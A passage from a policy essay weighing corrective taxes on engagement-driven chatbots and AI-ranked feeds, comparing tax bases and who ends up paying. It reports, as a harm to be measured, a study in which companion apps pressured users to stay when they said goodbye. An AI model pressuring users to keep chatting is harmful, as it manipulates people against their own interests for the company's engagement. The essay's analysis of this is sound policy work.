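The internality is the weakest part of all these calculations. Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, but that method fails when the question is whether people choose badly. Allcott and colleagues accept that researchers must make assumptions to decide which choices to trust. Their own estimate assumes that poor self-control causes all of the extra soda drinking associated with it. If people who report little self-control also like soda more, in ways the survey missed, the estimated internality is too high.

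It is harder to estimate how much an informed person would use a chatbot than how much soda they would drink. Dietitians know what sugar does, so their habits are a reasonable guide for soda, but there is no comparable group for chatbots. A psychologist may rarely talk to a companion app because of good judgement, or because they have plenty of friends.

Researchers can instead compare what people choose for later with what they choose on the spot. Allcott and colleagues describe an experiment in which shoppers ordered groceries in advance and could change the order at delivery. They tended to switch to less healthy food, and a third wanted to restrict their own ability to switch. A chatbot version could ask users on Sunday how long they want to chat each evening that week, then record how long they do. This would show whether people break their own plans, but it would not by itself put a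 price on doing so, and people who overestimate their self-control would understate the problem.

Defenders of sin taxes usually favor what people planned in advance over what they choose in the moment. But someone who planned on Sunday to chat less and then had an awful Wednesday may have good reason to change their mind. This objection seems stronger for companionship than for sugar, because the need for company is harder to predict. It is weaker for feeds, where many people say soon afterwards that they stayed longer than they meant to.

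### Harmless and helpful use

In the worked example, 950 people pay a tax because of harm that 50 people suffer. The simplest response is to return the revenue equally to everybody. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this moves money from people with self-control problems, who use more, to people without them. In the example, each of the 1,000 users would receive about $4.38 a month. An ordinary user loses $3.82 to the tax, counting both the payments and the hours given up, and comes out 56 cents ahead.

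The heavy users do worse. If the $2 an hour is harm to themselves, each one avoids about $17 of it and receives the same $4.38, but the tax costs them $23. A tax meant to help them therefore leaves them about $2 a month worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that the payments can outweigh the benefit when people with self-control problems cut back too little.

A charge that starts only above a certain number of hours avoids most of this. Belgroun and colleagues describe a proposal by Carnovale and Ramirez under which a platform would pay nothing for a user below the threshold and an increasing amount for time above it. Suppose the app in the example paid $2 for each hour beyond 15 a month and passed the charge on. Ordinary users would never reach the threshold. Heavy users would cut back to 20 hours, as they would under the tax aimed at them alone, and would each pay only $10. The gain would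 be the full $2,000 a month, and each heavy user would be $30 better off before the government returned any money. Such a charge works like a soft limit on hours, since people can go over it if they are willing to pay.

The charge above the threshold works so well because every heavy user in the example is harmed. If half of them were unharmed, perhaps because they are housebound and benefit from the chatbot's company, the best charge would fall to $1 an hour and the gain to $500 a month. Hours are easier to observe than harm but are an imperfect guide to it.

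O'Donoghue and Rabin propose a more unusual answer, a "sin licence" for consumers. The government sets a high tax but lets anyone buy an exemption in advance, for as little as a cent. People who, on reflection, want to eat potato chips buy the licence and eat them untaxed. People who would rather eat fewer don't buy it, and the tax helps them resist when they are tempted. A chatbot could offer the same choice at the start of each month.

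The scheme depends on people predicting their own needs. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that people tend to assume their current mood will last, so they may buy the wrong licence. Somebody who downloads a companion app in the week after a breakup is likely to overestimate how much company they will want in six months. A licence that expired every month would limit this problem, but people would have to decide more often. New users would also face the full tax before they had a chance to choose a licence.

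### The case for a low starting rate

Some advocates think the harm is serious enough to act on before anyone has measured it. Belgroun and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and point out that many countries tax carbon although the damage is hard to value. This is a reasonable argument for acting, but it doesn't determine how high the tax should be. Climate economists at least agree that an extra tonne of carbon does damage, whereas an extra hour with a chatbot may help one person and harm another.

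Carnovale and Ramirez suggest basing the charge on what the platform earns from the extra time, which is much easier to measure. Assuming a Kuaishou user watches for an hour a day, advertising brings in about 8 cents an hour, so a charge of that size would roughly cancel the company's reason to seek the extra hour. That is far less than the $2 that the self-control estimate implies. The 8 cents reflects the firm's incentive and the $2 reflects the user's mistake, so a government should be clear about which one it is trying to correct.

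A better defence of acting early is that a low rate can't do much damage. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare what a small tax does to people with and without self-control problems. People who choose well lose very little because they give up only hours they barely wanted, while people who overuse the product gain much more by giving up hours that were harming them. They guess that even a tax of 20 to 30 percent on potato chips would do fully rational people little harm.

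In the worked example, a tax of 10 cents an hour, less than a quarter of the best rate, gains $176 a month, which is more than 40 percent of the most that a uniform tax can achieve. If heavy users turned out to suffer no harm, the same tax would cost $24 a month across 1,000 people. With straight-line demand, half the best rate always achieves three-quarters of the maximum gain, twice the best rate achieves none of it, and any higher rate is worse than no tax. Starting low is therefore safer when the harm is uncertain.

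This argument has two weak points. First, metering hours and collecting the tax cost money even when the rate is low. In the example, a cost of 18 cents per user per month would wipe out the gain from a 10-cent tax. Second, the argument holds only if chatbots harm heavy users on balance. If each hour instead brought them $2 of benefit that they overlooked, the 10-cent tax would cause a loss of $224 a month. A low rate limits the damage from a wrong estimate, but the government still has to be fairly confident that the hours it discourages are harmful, and that confidence is easier to justify for feeds than for companion chatbots.

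Politics may push the rate too low. *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (Haavio and Kotakorpi, 2007) finds that the best tax is usually higher than the average self-control problem would suggest, and that voters usually choose a rate below it. If voters choose half the best rate, the tax still brings most of the benefit.

Pigou was more pessimistic. According to Knowledge Problem's *Pigou As Public Choice Economist, Not a Pigouvian*, he doubted that politicians would get the calculations right and expected them to write loopholes for favoured groups and look for more revenue. Earmarking the revenue can make these problems worse. Allcott and colleagues warn that a popular programme can run short of money if the soda tax that funds it reduces consumption more than expected. A government that funded school counsellors from a tax on hours of chatbot use would have a reason to want people to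 keep using chatbots.

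## What exactly to tax

An hourly tax on use works only if someone can count the hours. The main American laws and bills instead tax things that are easier to count, such as advertising income, users or tokens. A government could also tax particular design features, or try to measure the harm itself and tax that.

One way to compare these bases is by how much more a company would owe if a user stayed another hour. Under a well-designed corrective tax, that amount would be close to the harm that hour causes. If the amount is zero, the tax can still raise money, but it gives the company no new reason to let users leave sooner.

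### Advertising revenue

Companies already record their advertising income, so a tax on it needs few new measurements. From January 2027, Illinois will take 10 percent of what companies earn from targeted advertising in the state. According to EY's *Illinois budget includes new social media and digital taxes* (2026), a company has to pay once this income exceeds $1 million over 12 months. The tax depends on the viewer's location, which the company works out from contact information it holds. The law presumes that someone with an Illinois home, mailing or internet address is in Illinois.

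Illinois's tax covers automated advertising that uses "personal information about the people to whom the ads are being served". Feeds clearly qualify, since they pick advertisements partly from what each person has watched. ChatGPT is a harder case, because OpenAI matches advertisements to the conversation. Someone who asks about hiking boots could see an advertisement for boots even if OpenAI knew nothing else about them, and OpenAI might argue that this involves no personal information. Illinois could reply that what people tell a chatbot is highly personal, and that the law's examples of targeting data include recent online searches. It is also unclear who counts as the taxable provider, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Illinois Enacts 10% Tax on Targeted Advertising Services* (2026).

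A tax on advertising income would rise with time spent, but the charge per hour would be small. Kuaishou earns roughly 8 cents from advertising per hour of use, so a 10 percent tax would come to 0.8 cents, far below the $2 or so that the experiment on social media use implied.

A percentage tax also leaves the company with most of what an extra hour earns. Suppose an hour on a feed brings in 8 cents and costs 1 cent to provide. The company still makes 6.2 cents after a 10 percent tax and 3 cents after a 50 percent tax. Suppose instead that an hour with an assistant brings in 5 cents and costs 4 cents, because the model is expensive to run. The 10 percent tax halves the profit and the 50 percent tax turns it into a loss. These figures are invented, but if chatbots cost more to run than feeds for each dollar of advertising, the same tax reduces a chatbot maker's incentive to prolong sessions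 more than a feed company's.

Popa-Wyatt (2026), in *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification*, objects that advertising income is only a stand-in for harm. A platform that spreads more harmful material without earning more from advertising pays no more tax. She credits the economist Paul Romer with proposing an advertising tax that would push platforms toward subscriptions. Pushing companion chatbots toward subscriptions would achieve little, since Replika already sells them and still answered nearly a third of the test goodbyes with pressure to stay.

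Senator Chris Murphy's In Real Life (IRL) Act would set much higher rates. The largest social media companies would pay 50 percent on advertising income above $10 billion and lower rates on income below that, with an exemption of $500 million, according to his office's *Murphy Introduces Landmark IRL Act Proposal To Combat Social Isolation* (2026). The lowest rate is 10 percent, according to MediaPost's *Bill Would Tax Social Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026). A company with $30 billion of advertising income would owe $10 billion on the top $20 billion, plus a smaller amount on the rest, but it would owe nothing if it turned off its ranking algorithm. Because the rates rise with size, a large group could also pay less by splitting into smaller companies. The money would go to a fund for parks, libraries, clubs and other places where people meet.

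An earlier House bill has a simpler formula, a 50 percent tax on digital advertising income above $2.5 billion, according to *Congressman Auchincloss introduces the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025), from Representative Jake Auchincloss's office. At its early December pace of $3 billion a year, ChatGPT's advertising would slightly exceed that threshold if the bill covers assistants. It is also well above the $500 million exemption in Murphy's IRL Act, but that tax applies only to social media. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027.

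### Users

Chicago has taxed social media companies based on their number of users since January 2026. Moss Adams' *Tax Changes Impacting Chicago Starting 2026* (2026) quotes the ordinance's aim of taxing companies on their "monetization of consumer engagement and consumer data". That is close to the case for taxing engagement-driven AI, but the amount owed doesn't depend on how engaged users are. EY's *Chicago's new social media amusement tax is effective January 1, 2026* (2026) explains that a company pays $0.50 a month for each Chicago user above 100,000. A user is a city resident who uses social media in Chicago through a registered account and whose data the company collects. Each user counts once a month, whether or not they pay for the service.

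Chicago expected its social media tax to raise $31 million in 2026. The tax raised $16.4 million from ten companies in the first four months, according to a Chicago Sun-Times report quoted in Wirepoints' *Mayor Johnson's social media tax generating windfall of revenue amid legal challenge*. At that pace it would raise $49.2 million for the year. The city has not been spending the money because of the legal challenge, according to WBBM Newsradio's *Chicago social media tax bringing in more than expected*. WBBM puts the tax's threshold at 500,000 users, but EY's account of the ordinance puts it at 100,000.

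If the $16.4 million covers four monthly payments, the companies counted roughly 8.2 million taxable users a month. Adding the 100,000 exempt users for each of ten companies brings the total to 9.2 million, more than three times the city's population of about 2.7 million. This is plausible because people use several platforms, but EY warns that companies may count people with multiple accounts more than once.

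The Illinois fee, which starts in January 2027, rises in steps. A platform will owe 10 cents a month for each Illinois user above 100,000, 25 cents for each above 500,000 and 50 cents for each above 1 million. PwC's *Illinois legislature passes budget bill with new digital taxes* (2026) gives the amount due at each step: $40,000 for a platform with 500,000 users and $165,000 for one with 1 million. A platform with 5 million Illinois users would owe

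$165,000 + 4,000,000 × $0.50 = $2,165,000

a month, or about $26 million a year. That is 43 cents per user per month, and the platform may not raise its prices in Illinois to recover the money. Some summaries leave it unclear whether the first 100,000 users are free. EisnerAmper's *Illinois Social Media Platform Fee* charges the 10 cents only on users above that number, which fits the first step, since 400,000 × $0.10 is exactly $40,000.

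Illinois's social media tax law doesn't define a user. In *Illinois' New Social Media Tax Is a Shambles*, a critique from the Tax Foundation think tank, Walczak asks whether the word means a person or an account. Someone with both Facebook and Instagram might count once or twice, so at the top rate Meta, which owns both, would owe either $6 or $12 a year for that person. The law also doesn't settle whether to count a traveller who opens an app while changing planes in Chicago, or somebody who reads a Reddit thread without logging in. The phrase "collects data" is vague too, because a platform can receive data about people who visit another website that carries its advertisements.

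Walczak opposes the fee on principle, but its supporters would also have to solve these practical problems. Chicago's definition already solves some of them by counting only Chicago residents with registered accounts. Companies would still have to work out where people live, and Plante Moran's *Illinois revenue omnibus has significant changes* (2026) reports that many businesses don't collect user locations or monthly counts in a form they could use for tax. The state can audit the platforms' figures, as Staats notes in *3 New Taxes for the Digital Age* (2026), but auditors also need a definition of a user.

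Walczak found careless drafting elsewhere in the law. The law raises the fee with inflation but rounds the result down to the nearest whole number. After 3 percent inflation, 50 cents would become 51.5 cents, which one reading of the rule would round down to zero. The penalty for not paying is 100 percent of the unpaid fee each month, and it may compound. On a bill of $2,165,000, a six-month delay would raise the total to about $15 million without compounding and about $139 million with it. According to EY, the legislature expects to address further details before the fee takes effect.

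Better drafting would not tie the fee more closely to harm. After a person first opens the app each month, further use does not increase the fee. At the 50-cent rate, a platform pays 5 cents an hour for someone who uses it 10 hours a month and less than 1 cent an hour for someone who uses it 60 hours. If the harm comes mainly from heavy use, the platform pays the most per hour for light users, whose use does the least harm.

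### Whether chatbots count as social media

Both user taxes were written for social media, so a chatbot maker owes them only if its product counts as social media. In Illinois, the product must meet three conditions, which PwC lists. People must be able to open an account to create, share and view user-made content. At least some users must be able to make content that others can see. The service's main purpose, in the wording Walczak quotes, must be to let people interact with "content generated by other users".

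ChatGPT almost certainly fails the last condition, because the model writes the replies and sharing conversations, though possible, isn't the product's main purpose. Replika probably fails too, because each person talks privately to their own companion.

It is unclear whether Character.AI would owe the Illinois fee. Its users create many of the characters, other users talk to them, and the app has a social feed. Illinois could argue that talking to a character somebody else designed is interacting with another user's content. Character.AI could answer that its model writes every line. Whether a companion app owes the fee might therefore depend on who wrote the character, which has little to do with harm. In the tests of how apps respond to goodbyes, Replika and Character.AI pressured users to stay at fairly similar rates.

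Character.AI has little money at stake in any case. If half of its 20 million monthly users are American and are distributed in proportion to state population, about 370,000 would be in Illinois. The fee would then be about $27,000 a month, or less than a dollar per user per year.

Chicago's definition looks wider but may still leave out AI chatbots. According to Reed Smith's *Chicago's new social media amusement tax*, it covers apps on which people view, share or engage with images, video and audio, including AI content. EY lists exclusions for search services, online games, cloud software and websites whose content doesn't come from users, even if they offer chat. ChatGPT probably counts as cloud software, and a companion app whose maker writes the characters could qualify for the last exclusion. The mention of AI seems more likely to matter for AI-made clips on ordinary social media feeds.

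Another Illinois law targets habit-forming design directly but has the same gap. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0664* defines an "addictive social media platform" as a covered platform that offers an addictive feed. Covered platforms are limited to services that are meant to connect people and that let them build profiles and lists of other users. A chatbot that doesn't connect users with each other falls outside the act, however habit-forming it is.

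California's 2025 companion chatbot law is a better starting point for a tax. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship across conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, as well as some game characters and voice-activated speakers. The definition plainly covers Replika and Character.AI but not coding agents, which write and test software on their own.

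General assistants are the difficult case. ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations and can meet some people's social needs, so the definition arguably covers it. A good reason to include it is that people who use companion apps can come to see a plain chatbot in much the same way. But in a survey of British adults, only 4 percent used AI for company or emotional support every day. A flat fee on every ChatGPT user would mostly fall on people who use it for tasks like recipes and spreadsheets. A definition based on what a product can do works well for safety rules, which cost little to apply to everyone, but less well for a tax, which should depend on how people use the product.

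### Minutes

Time spent is the tax base closest to the theory. Belgroun and colleagues would tax platforms for the attention they capture, and the Carnovale and Ramirez version would charge only for time above a threshold. None of the Chicago, Illinois or congressional measures taxes time. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) covers targets from data centres to robotaxis, but none of its 34 headings is a tax on time spent.

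Companies already have data on time spent, since they use it to compare versions of their products. Phones record it too, which let the economists in the social media experiment pay people for each hour they cut. A tax authority could compare the two sets of records, though phone records would miss use on a laptop.

The harder part is defining a minute of use. An app may be open while its owner sleeps, and a feed with autoplay can keep running. A chatbot user may spend five minutes reading a long reply without touching the screen, or talk to the chatbot while cooking. A rule could stop the clock after a set period without a tap, swipe or spoken word. It would miscount some minutes, but those errors would matter less than charging the same amount for ten minutes a month as for ten hours a day, as a per-user fee would.

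A flat charge requires only the total minutes of use in the state. At one cent a minute, the company would report that total and pay 60 cents for each hour. A charge that starts above a certain number of hours is fairer and spares ordinary users from the tax, but it requires a record for each person. If the charge applied only beyond 15 hours a month, someone could spend 14 hours on each of two accounts, or on each of two companies' apps, without triggering it. To prevent this, companies or the government would have to identify people and combine their records, including how long they talk to a companion at night, and everyone would lose some privacy.

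There is decent evidence for taxing time spent on feeds, since self-control problems explain about a third of social media use, though a flat charge would also fall on the other two-thirds. The case is weaker for chatbots because people chose how long to talk in the studies that linked time to loneliness, so longer use may not have caused the loneliness. A coding agent can work for hours unattended, so a law would have to count only the time a person spends using it.

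### Tokens

Language models bill by the token, so their makers have accurate counts and prices. The official title of U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) describes "a tax on artificial intelligence token usage", but the bill would tax money and not a count. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, a company that develops, modifies or sells access to a large AI model would pay whichever of these is larger:

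- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes
- 3 percent of what customers pay for its AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that these rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and would rise with unemployment above that. The money would pay for public jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

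A company that sells all its tokens at market value owes the 3 percent tax on sales. The 2 percent tax on the tokens' market value applies only when customers pay less than two-thirds of what the tokens are worth, as they might on an app with many free users. A companion app that processed $10 million worth of tokens and collected $5 million would owe $200,000 on the tokens instead of $150,000 on the sales.

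The bill would therefore tax some free chatbots, but probably not free use of ChatGPT. If all of OpenAI's revenue of roughly $50 billion a year counted as payment for AI services, the company would owe $1.5 billion. The token calculation would give a larger figure only if OpenAI processed more than $75 billion worth of tokens. Below that level, another hour of free chat would raise the tax only if it brought in advertising revenue and the law treated that revenue as payment for an AI service.

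A 3 percent revenue tax would collect very little per user from companion apps. MiniMax's consumer apps brought in $42.6 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace the tax would come to about $2.6 million a year, or about 9 cents for each of the 27.6 million monthly users MiniMax had in 2025. If an employer spends $200 a month on a coding agent for one programmer, the tax would be $72 a year.

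The evidence suggests the bill's tax would fall mostly on work tools. Advertising makes up only about 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue, so most of its payment would come from subscriptions and sales to businesses. Companies would pay little or nothing on ranked feeds, the most profitable engagement-driven products, because a ranking model usually produces scores rather than text for sale. Ramzanali lists "AI companies and enterprise users" as the payers of taxes on AI products, including token taxes. A tax on work tools suits the purpose of the bill's sponsors, who are worried about lost jobs rather than lonely users.

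The bill treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, differently. The company that deploys such a model pays if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Representative Greg Casar's office. A person who runs a companion on a home computer would owe nothing. A company that built a companion app on an open-weight model might also owe nothing, since the app entertains customers and replaces no workers. But PRIA's summary includes companies that modify models, as most companion app makers would, so the bill may still tax them.

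A levy on the number of tokens would work differently from a tax on their value. Before each reply, a language model normally processes the whole conversation so far. If every exchange adds 150 tokens, the model processes 150 for the first exchange, 300 for the second and so on, for a total of about 275,000 after 60 exchanges and 1.1 million after 120. If 60 exchanges take an hour, the second hour uses about three times as many tokens as the first. A per-token levy would therefore fall most heavily on long, unbroken conversations, which may be the ones to worry about. In practice, companies shorten old conversations and reuse earlier processing, so the increase is smaller. The levy would still fall mainly on coding agents, which can process millions of tokens in a single task.

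Other measures of computing are further from the harm. Senator Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act prices computational processing in units of 10 kilobytes of binary data (Leahey 2026). One unit holds about 1,700 words of plain text, or several minutes of reading, while a five-megabyte video clip would be 500 units. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. That may make sense for the costs data centres impose on their neighbours, but an hour with an AI companion uses no more electricity when it harms the user than when it helps.

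### Design features

Sometimes the problem is how a product behaves, not how long people use it. In the British trial, everyone talked to the AI for about the same amount of time, but people became more attached to the warmer versions. In such cases, taxing the behaviour would be more direct than taxing hours of use.

Lawmakers have already listed features that could serve as a tax base. The Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that senators reintroduced in 2025, names endless scrolling, autoplay, rewards for time spent and notifications among the features that increase minors' use. An inspector can find all of these by opening the app.

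The choices that matter most in a chatbot are harder to see because only the company has records of them. They include how much weight the company gives to users' approval in training, and whether it chooses new versions based on how many people come back. OpenAI's pledge not to optimise for time spent is a claim about these choices, so a tax that depended on that pledge would need auditors who could inspect training runs and test results.

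The IRL Act taxes advertising income, but it is also partly a design tax. MediaPost reports that it applies only if a platform uses automated systems to promote content based on users' personal data. A platform that showed posts in date order would pay nothing. A regulator could check fairly easily whether a feed is personalized by comparing the feeds of two test accounts that follow the same people but have different viewing histories.

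This test has only two outcomes, so a platform that made its ranking much less gripping, perhaps by no longer predicting which clips people will watch to the end, would owe as much as before. For the company with $30 billion of advertising income, more than $10 billion a year would depend on the result, so its lawyers would scrutinize the definition. It is unclear, for example, whether a feed sorted by topics the user has picked would count as using personal data.

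A finer tax would set a separate rate for each feature, but there is little evidence on what the rates should be. Nobody has shown how much more harm autoplay does than notifications. The goodbye experiment is one of the few that compare tactics, and the researchers measured extra time, not harm. A list of banned or required features needs less precision than a list of tax rates, so licence conditions may be a better way to regulate features than a tax.

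### Measured harm

Popa-Wyatt, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, proposes taxing harm more directly. Her Digital Harm Levy would depend on a platform's Harmful Content Exposure Rate,

exposure rate = harmful impressions / all impressions,

where an impression is one showing of one item to one user. An independent regulator would decide which categories of content are harmful. A platform could lower its bill by showing less of that content, without having to delete anything.

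Platforms hold the necessary records, and Popa-Wyatt notes that YouTube already publishes a similar figure, the estimated share of views going to videos that break its rules. She suggests building the audits on European rules that give approved researchers access to platform data, and collecting the money through Britain's existing tax on digital services. Her claim that the levy is technically feasible seems fair as far as the counting goes, but deciding what is harmful would be much more contentious, and in the United States it would raise free-speech questions.

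A levy based only on the rate of exposure to harmful content can fall even when users see no less of it. Suppose a feed shows 10 billion items a month, of which 50 million are harmful, for an exposure rate of 0.5 percent. If the feed gets people to watch another 10 billion items, all harmless, the rate falls to 0.25 percent and the levy goes down, although users have seen just as much harmful content and spent twice as long on the feed. Charging for each harmful impression would avoid this.

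The levy also covers a different harm from the one economists have measured on social media. Someone who plans to watch cooking videos for ten minutes and continues until two in the morning has an exposure rate of zero. The self-control problems and lost sleep come from total viewing time rather than any single clip. The levy is better suited to content about self-harm or eating disorders, where one item can do damage.

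For chatbots, a regulator could count harmful replies instead of clips. In one study, researchers had a language model say goodbye to six companion apps and counted the replies that pressured it to stay. A levy could charge each company according to how often its app pressured users. Flourish, the only app in the study that never did, would pay nothing.

Such a test would need more than the 200 conversations the researchers had with each app. With 200, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the difference between PolyBuzz's 59 percent and Talkie's 57 percent could be due to chance. With 5,000, the margin would be under 1.5 points, and the conversations would be cheap to run because a language model plays the user. The test would still measure a behaviour that probably harms people, not the harm itself. The companies' records don't show whether a user lost sleep or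 stopped seeing friends, so a government would need to survey users or link usage data to health records, which few people would welcome.

### Five products under six bases

The table applies each base to three engagement-driven products and two others that a well-aimed tax should leave alone.

| Base | Companion app | Assistant with advertising | AI-ranked feed | Coding agent | Model on the user's own computer |
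|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | Misses subscriptions and virtual items | Reaches the free and cheaper plans | Reaches most of the income | Nothing to tax | Nothing to tax |
| Users | Same fee for light and heavy users | Falls mostly on people with everyday tasks | Same fee for light and heavy users | A fee for each programmer | Nobody keeps a count |
| Minutes | Rises with use | Rises with use, including work | Rises with use, with the best evidence of harm | Must separate the person's time from the agent's | Nobody keeps a count |
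| Tokens | Very small charge | Small charge, perhaps none for free chats | Little or nothing | Largest charge | Nothing for private use |
| Design features | Pressure to stay is testable, training choices are hidden | Mostly hidden training choices | Autoplay, endless scrolling and ranking are visible | Few relevant features | The user chooses the features |
| Measured harm | Test conversations | Test conversations | Count of harmful items shown | Close to zero | Nobody can sample it |

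A token tax would charge the coding agent most and the feed least, which is almost the reverse of the order a corrective tax should follow. A user fee would follow the right order only if the law also defined which products it covers, because the fee alone would apply to companions and work tools alike.

For feeds, advertising revenue is a reasonable starting base. It is easy to audit, and the evidence on time spent is strong enough to justify moving to minutes later. Companion apps have no equally convenient base, since most of their money comes from subscriptions and virtual items. A tax on all of their revenue would at least reach them, but a subscriber who talks for an hour and one who talks all night would generate the same tax.

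Unlike subscription income, MiniMax's income from virtual items can grow with each extra hour of use. A higher tax rate on virtual items than on subscriptions would fall on the part of a companion app's business that most rewards long use. MiniMax already records the two separately in its accounts, though other companies might not. The rate could also rise if an app failed a goodbye test, which measures how it treats people who try to leave. The tax would then depend on both income that accountants can check and the app's treatment of its users.

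## Who ends up paying

Whichever base a government chooses, the company that pays the tax may not be the one that bears it. The company can raise its prices, charge advertisers more, offer free users less or accept a lower profit. Economists call the final division of the burden the *incidence* of a tax. Incidence affects whether a corrective tax works, because a tax borne by the company can change only what the company does, while one passed on to users may also change how long they use the product. It also largely determines whether the tax is fair.

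### How buyers and sellers split a tax

In a competitive market, the side that finds it harder to change its behavior bears more of the tax. For a small tax,

buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

where the demand elasticity is the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and the supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the amount offered when sellers receive 1 percent more. Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month and the government adds a $1 tax. If the demand elasticity is 0.5 and the supply elasticity is 1.5, buyers bear three-quarters of the tax. The price rises to $10.75, and sellers keep $9.75. If the two elasticities are the other way round, buyers bear only 25 cents. The result is the same whether the law sends the bill to the app or to its subscribers.

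A second rule applies to products like software, where each additional customer costs about the same to serve. *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) explains that competing sellers of such products already charge roughly what the product costs them, so they cannot absorb a tax without losing money, and buyers pay all of it. A monopolist has a profit margin from which it can absorb the tax, and how much it absorbs depends on the shape of the demand curve.

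A hypothetical app costs its maker $2 a month per subscriber to run. It would have 1,000 subscribers if it were free, and it loses 50 for every dollar added to the monthly price. The most profitable price is $11. A monthly tax of $1 per subscriber raises that price to $11.50, so buyers pay half the tax.

Companion apps probably fall between these cases. Many apps offer something similar, which suggests that makers would pass most of a tax on to subscribers. But someone attached to a particular companion doesn't regard another app as a substitute, which gives the maker some monopoly power. Attached users are the least able to leave, so they would bear the largest share if the maker could charge them separately. A flat subscription fee partly prevents this, but selling virtual items doesn't if the most attached users buy the most.

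### Soda and cigarettes

Consumers pay most of a soda tax through higher prices. *Outcomes Following Taxation of Sugar-Sweetened Beverages* (Andreyeva, Marple and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from around the world and estimated that sellers pass on 82 percent of the tax on average, with an uncertainty range of 66 to 98 percent. *Evaluation of Changes in Prices and Purchases* (2024) found that sellers in five American cities, including Philadelphia, passed on 92 percent, and the price of taxed drinks rose by about a third.

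Mexico's national tax of one peso a litre raised soda prices by roughly the full amount, while early studies of the tax in Berkeley, California, found that only about half of it reached shoppers. This fits the theory, since a Berkeley shopper can drive a few minutes to an untaxed shop and most Mexicans cannot. The five-city average, which includes Oakland, next to Berkeley, fits less well. The early Berkeley studies covered the first months of the tax, when some shops may not have changed their prices yet.

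Cigarette companies have generally passed the full amount of a tax on to smokers, and sometimes more. This is to be expected in an industry with a few large sellers and addicted customers.

The evidence from soda taxes applies reasonably well to paid companion subscriptions. If companies passed on 80 to 90 percent of a 10 percent tax, a $9.99 plan would cost subscribers 80 to 90 cents more a month. But only about one in sixteen users of MiniMax's consumer apps pays anything, and soda taxes are a poor guide to how a tax would affect the other fifteen.

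### When users pay nothing

In one simple case, a tax on a free product stays entirely with the company. If running the platform costs almost nothing, its profit after a tax at rate t is

(1 − t) × revenue,

and whatever plan earned the most revenue before the tax still earns the most after it. The company has no reason to change its advertising prices or its product. Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, describe this result and warn that it may not survive competition between platforms.

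It also fails when running costs are large, as they are for chatbots, because a revenue tax then takes a much bigger share of the profit. A company that loses money still owes the tax. A feed company could therefore absorb a small revenue tax fairly comfortably, while a chatbot maker would have more reason to pass it on to someone else.

Advertisers may end up paying some of the tax. If a shoe company pays more to advertise, it may pass some of the cost on through higher shoe prices. Customers who never open the feed would then pay part of a tax meant to correct the feed's harm.

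Paying subscribers could also bear the cost. If governments everywhere charged OpenAI the top Illinois rate of 50 cents a month for every ChatGPT user, the company would owe about $500 million a month on its roughly one billion users. About 100 million of them pay, so recovering the whole charge from subscribers would take an extra $5 a month from each. That would raise the $20 plan to $25, and many subscribers would presumably leave.

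The same charge comes to $6 a year per free user, roughly twice what ChatGPT now earns in advertising per weekly user. Advertising revenue per user varies widely between countries, and an American user surely brings in more than the average. Still, OpenAI would have a strong reason to spend less on free users or to have fewer of them. It could cut the daily allowance, switch them to a cheaper model or show more advertisements. None of these changes would appear in a price index, but each would make the free service worse, so users would bear that part of the tax through lower quality.

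Kind and Schjelderup (2024), in *Taxation and Multi-Sided Platform Industries*, a review of the theory, note that a tax per user can drive out the people who value a service least. A tax on advertising revenue can lead a platform to start charging its users. Who leaves matters for a corrective tax, because the people who value a companion app least are probably its occasional users, and they are also the least likely to come to harm. A per-user fee could remove them and leave the heaviest users in place.

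### A tax that lowers the price

The formula for buyers and sellers assumes one product and one group of customers, but a platform may sell to both users and advertisers. Kind, Koethenbuerger and Schjelderup showed that raising a percentage tax on one side of such a business can increase output, whereas the same tax would reduce output in an ordinary market.

The case that matters here is a product whose users both pay a subscription and see advertisements, as people on ChatGPT's $8 Go plan do. Kind and Schjelderup give the condition for a monopoly platform. A higher tax on what users pay will lower the price and bring in more users whenever

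advertising income from one more user > cost of serving one more user.

The invented app from earlier shows how. Suppose it now also earns $6 a month in advertising from each subscriber and still spends $2 on running costs. Each subscriber brings in $4 before paying for the subscription, so the most profitable price falls from $11 to $8, and 600 people subscribe. Now suppose the government takes 20 percent of subscription revenue but doesn't tax advertising. If the app stays at $8, its monthly profit is $6,240. If it cuts the price to $7.50, it gains 25 subscribers and earns $6,250. Because the tax applies only to subscriptions, the company does better by accepting slightly less subscription revenue to get more from advertising.

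Taxing companion subscriptions but not advertising could increase the number of users and advertisements and give companies a stronger reason to keep people online. But if advertising income were only $1 and running costs were $4, the same tax would raise the most profitable price from $11.50 to about $11.88.

Chatbots are probably closer to the second version now. ChatGPT's advertising earns about $3 a year per weekly user, and serving a busy user very likely costs more than that. The condition could start to hold if OpenAI came near its forecast of roughly $36 per user in 2030 and running costs fell.

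Kind, Koethenbuerger and Schjelderup (2009) describe a case in which a tax on advertisements leads to more of them. This can happen when users strongly dislike advertisements, which is also when the argument for taxing them seems strongest.

These results come from models, mostly of a single platform with no rivals, and show what can happen under certain conditions. One modest practical lesson is that a tax on companion apps should cover both subscriptions and advertising, since taxing only one gives the maker a reason to shift toward the other.

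### What the large platforms did in Europe

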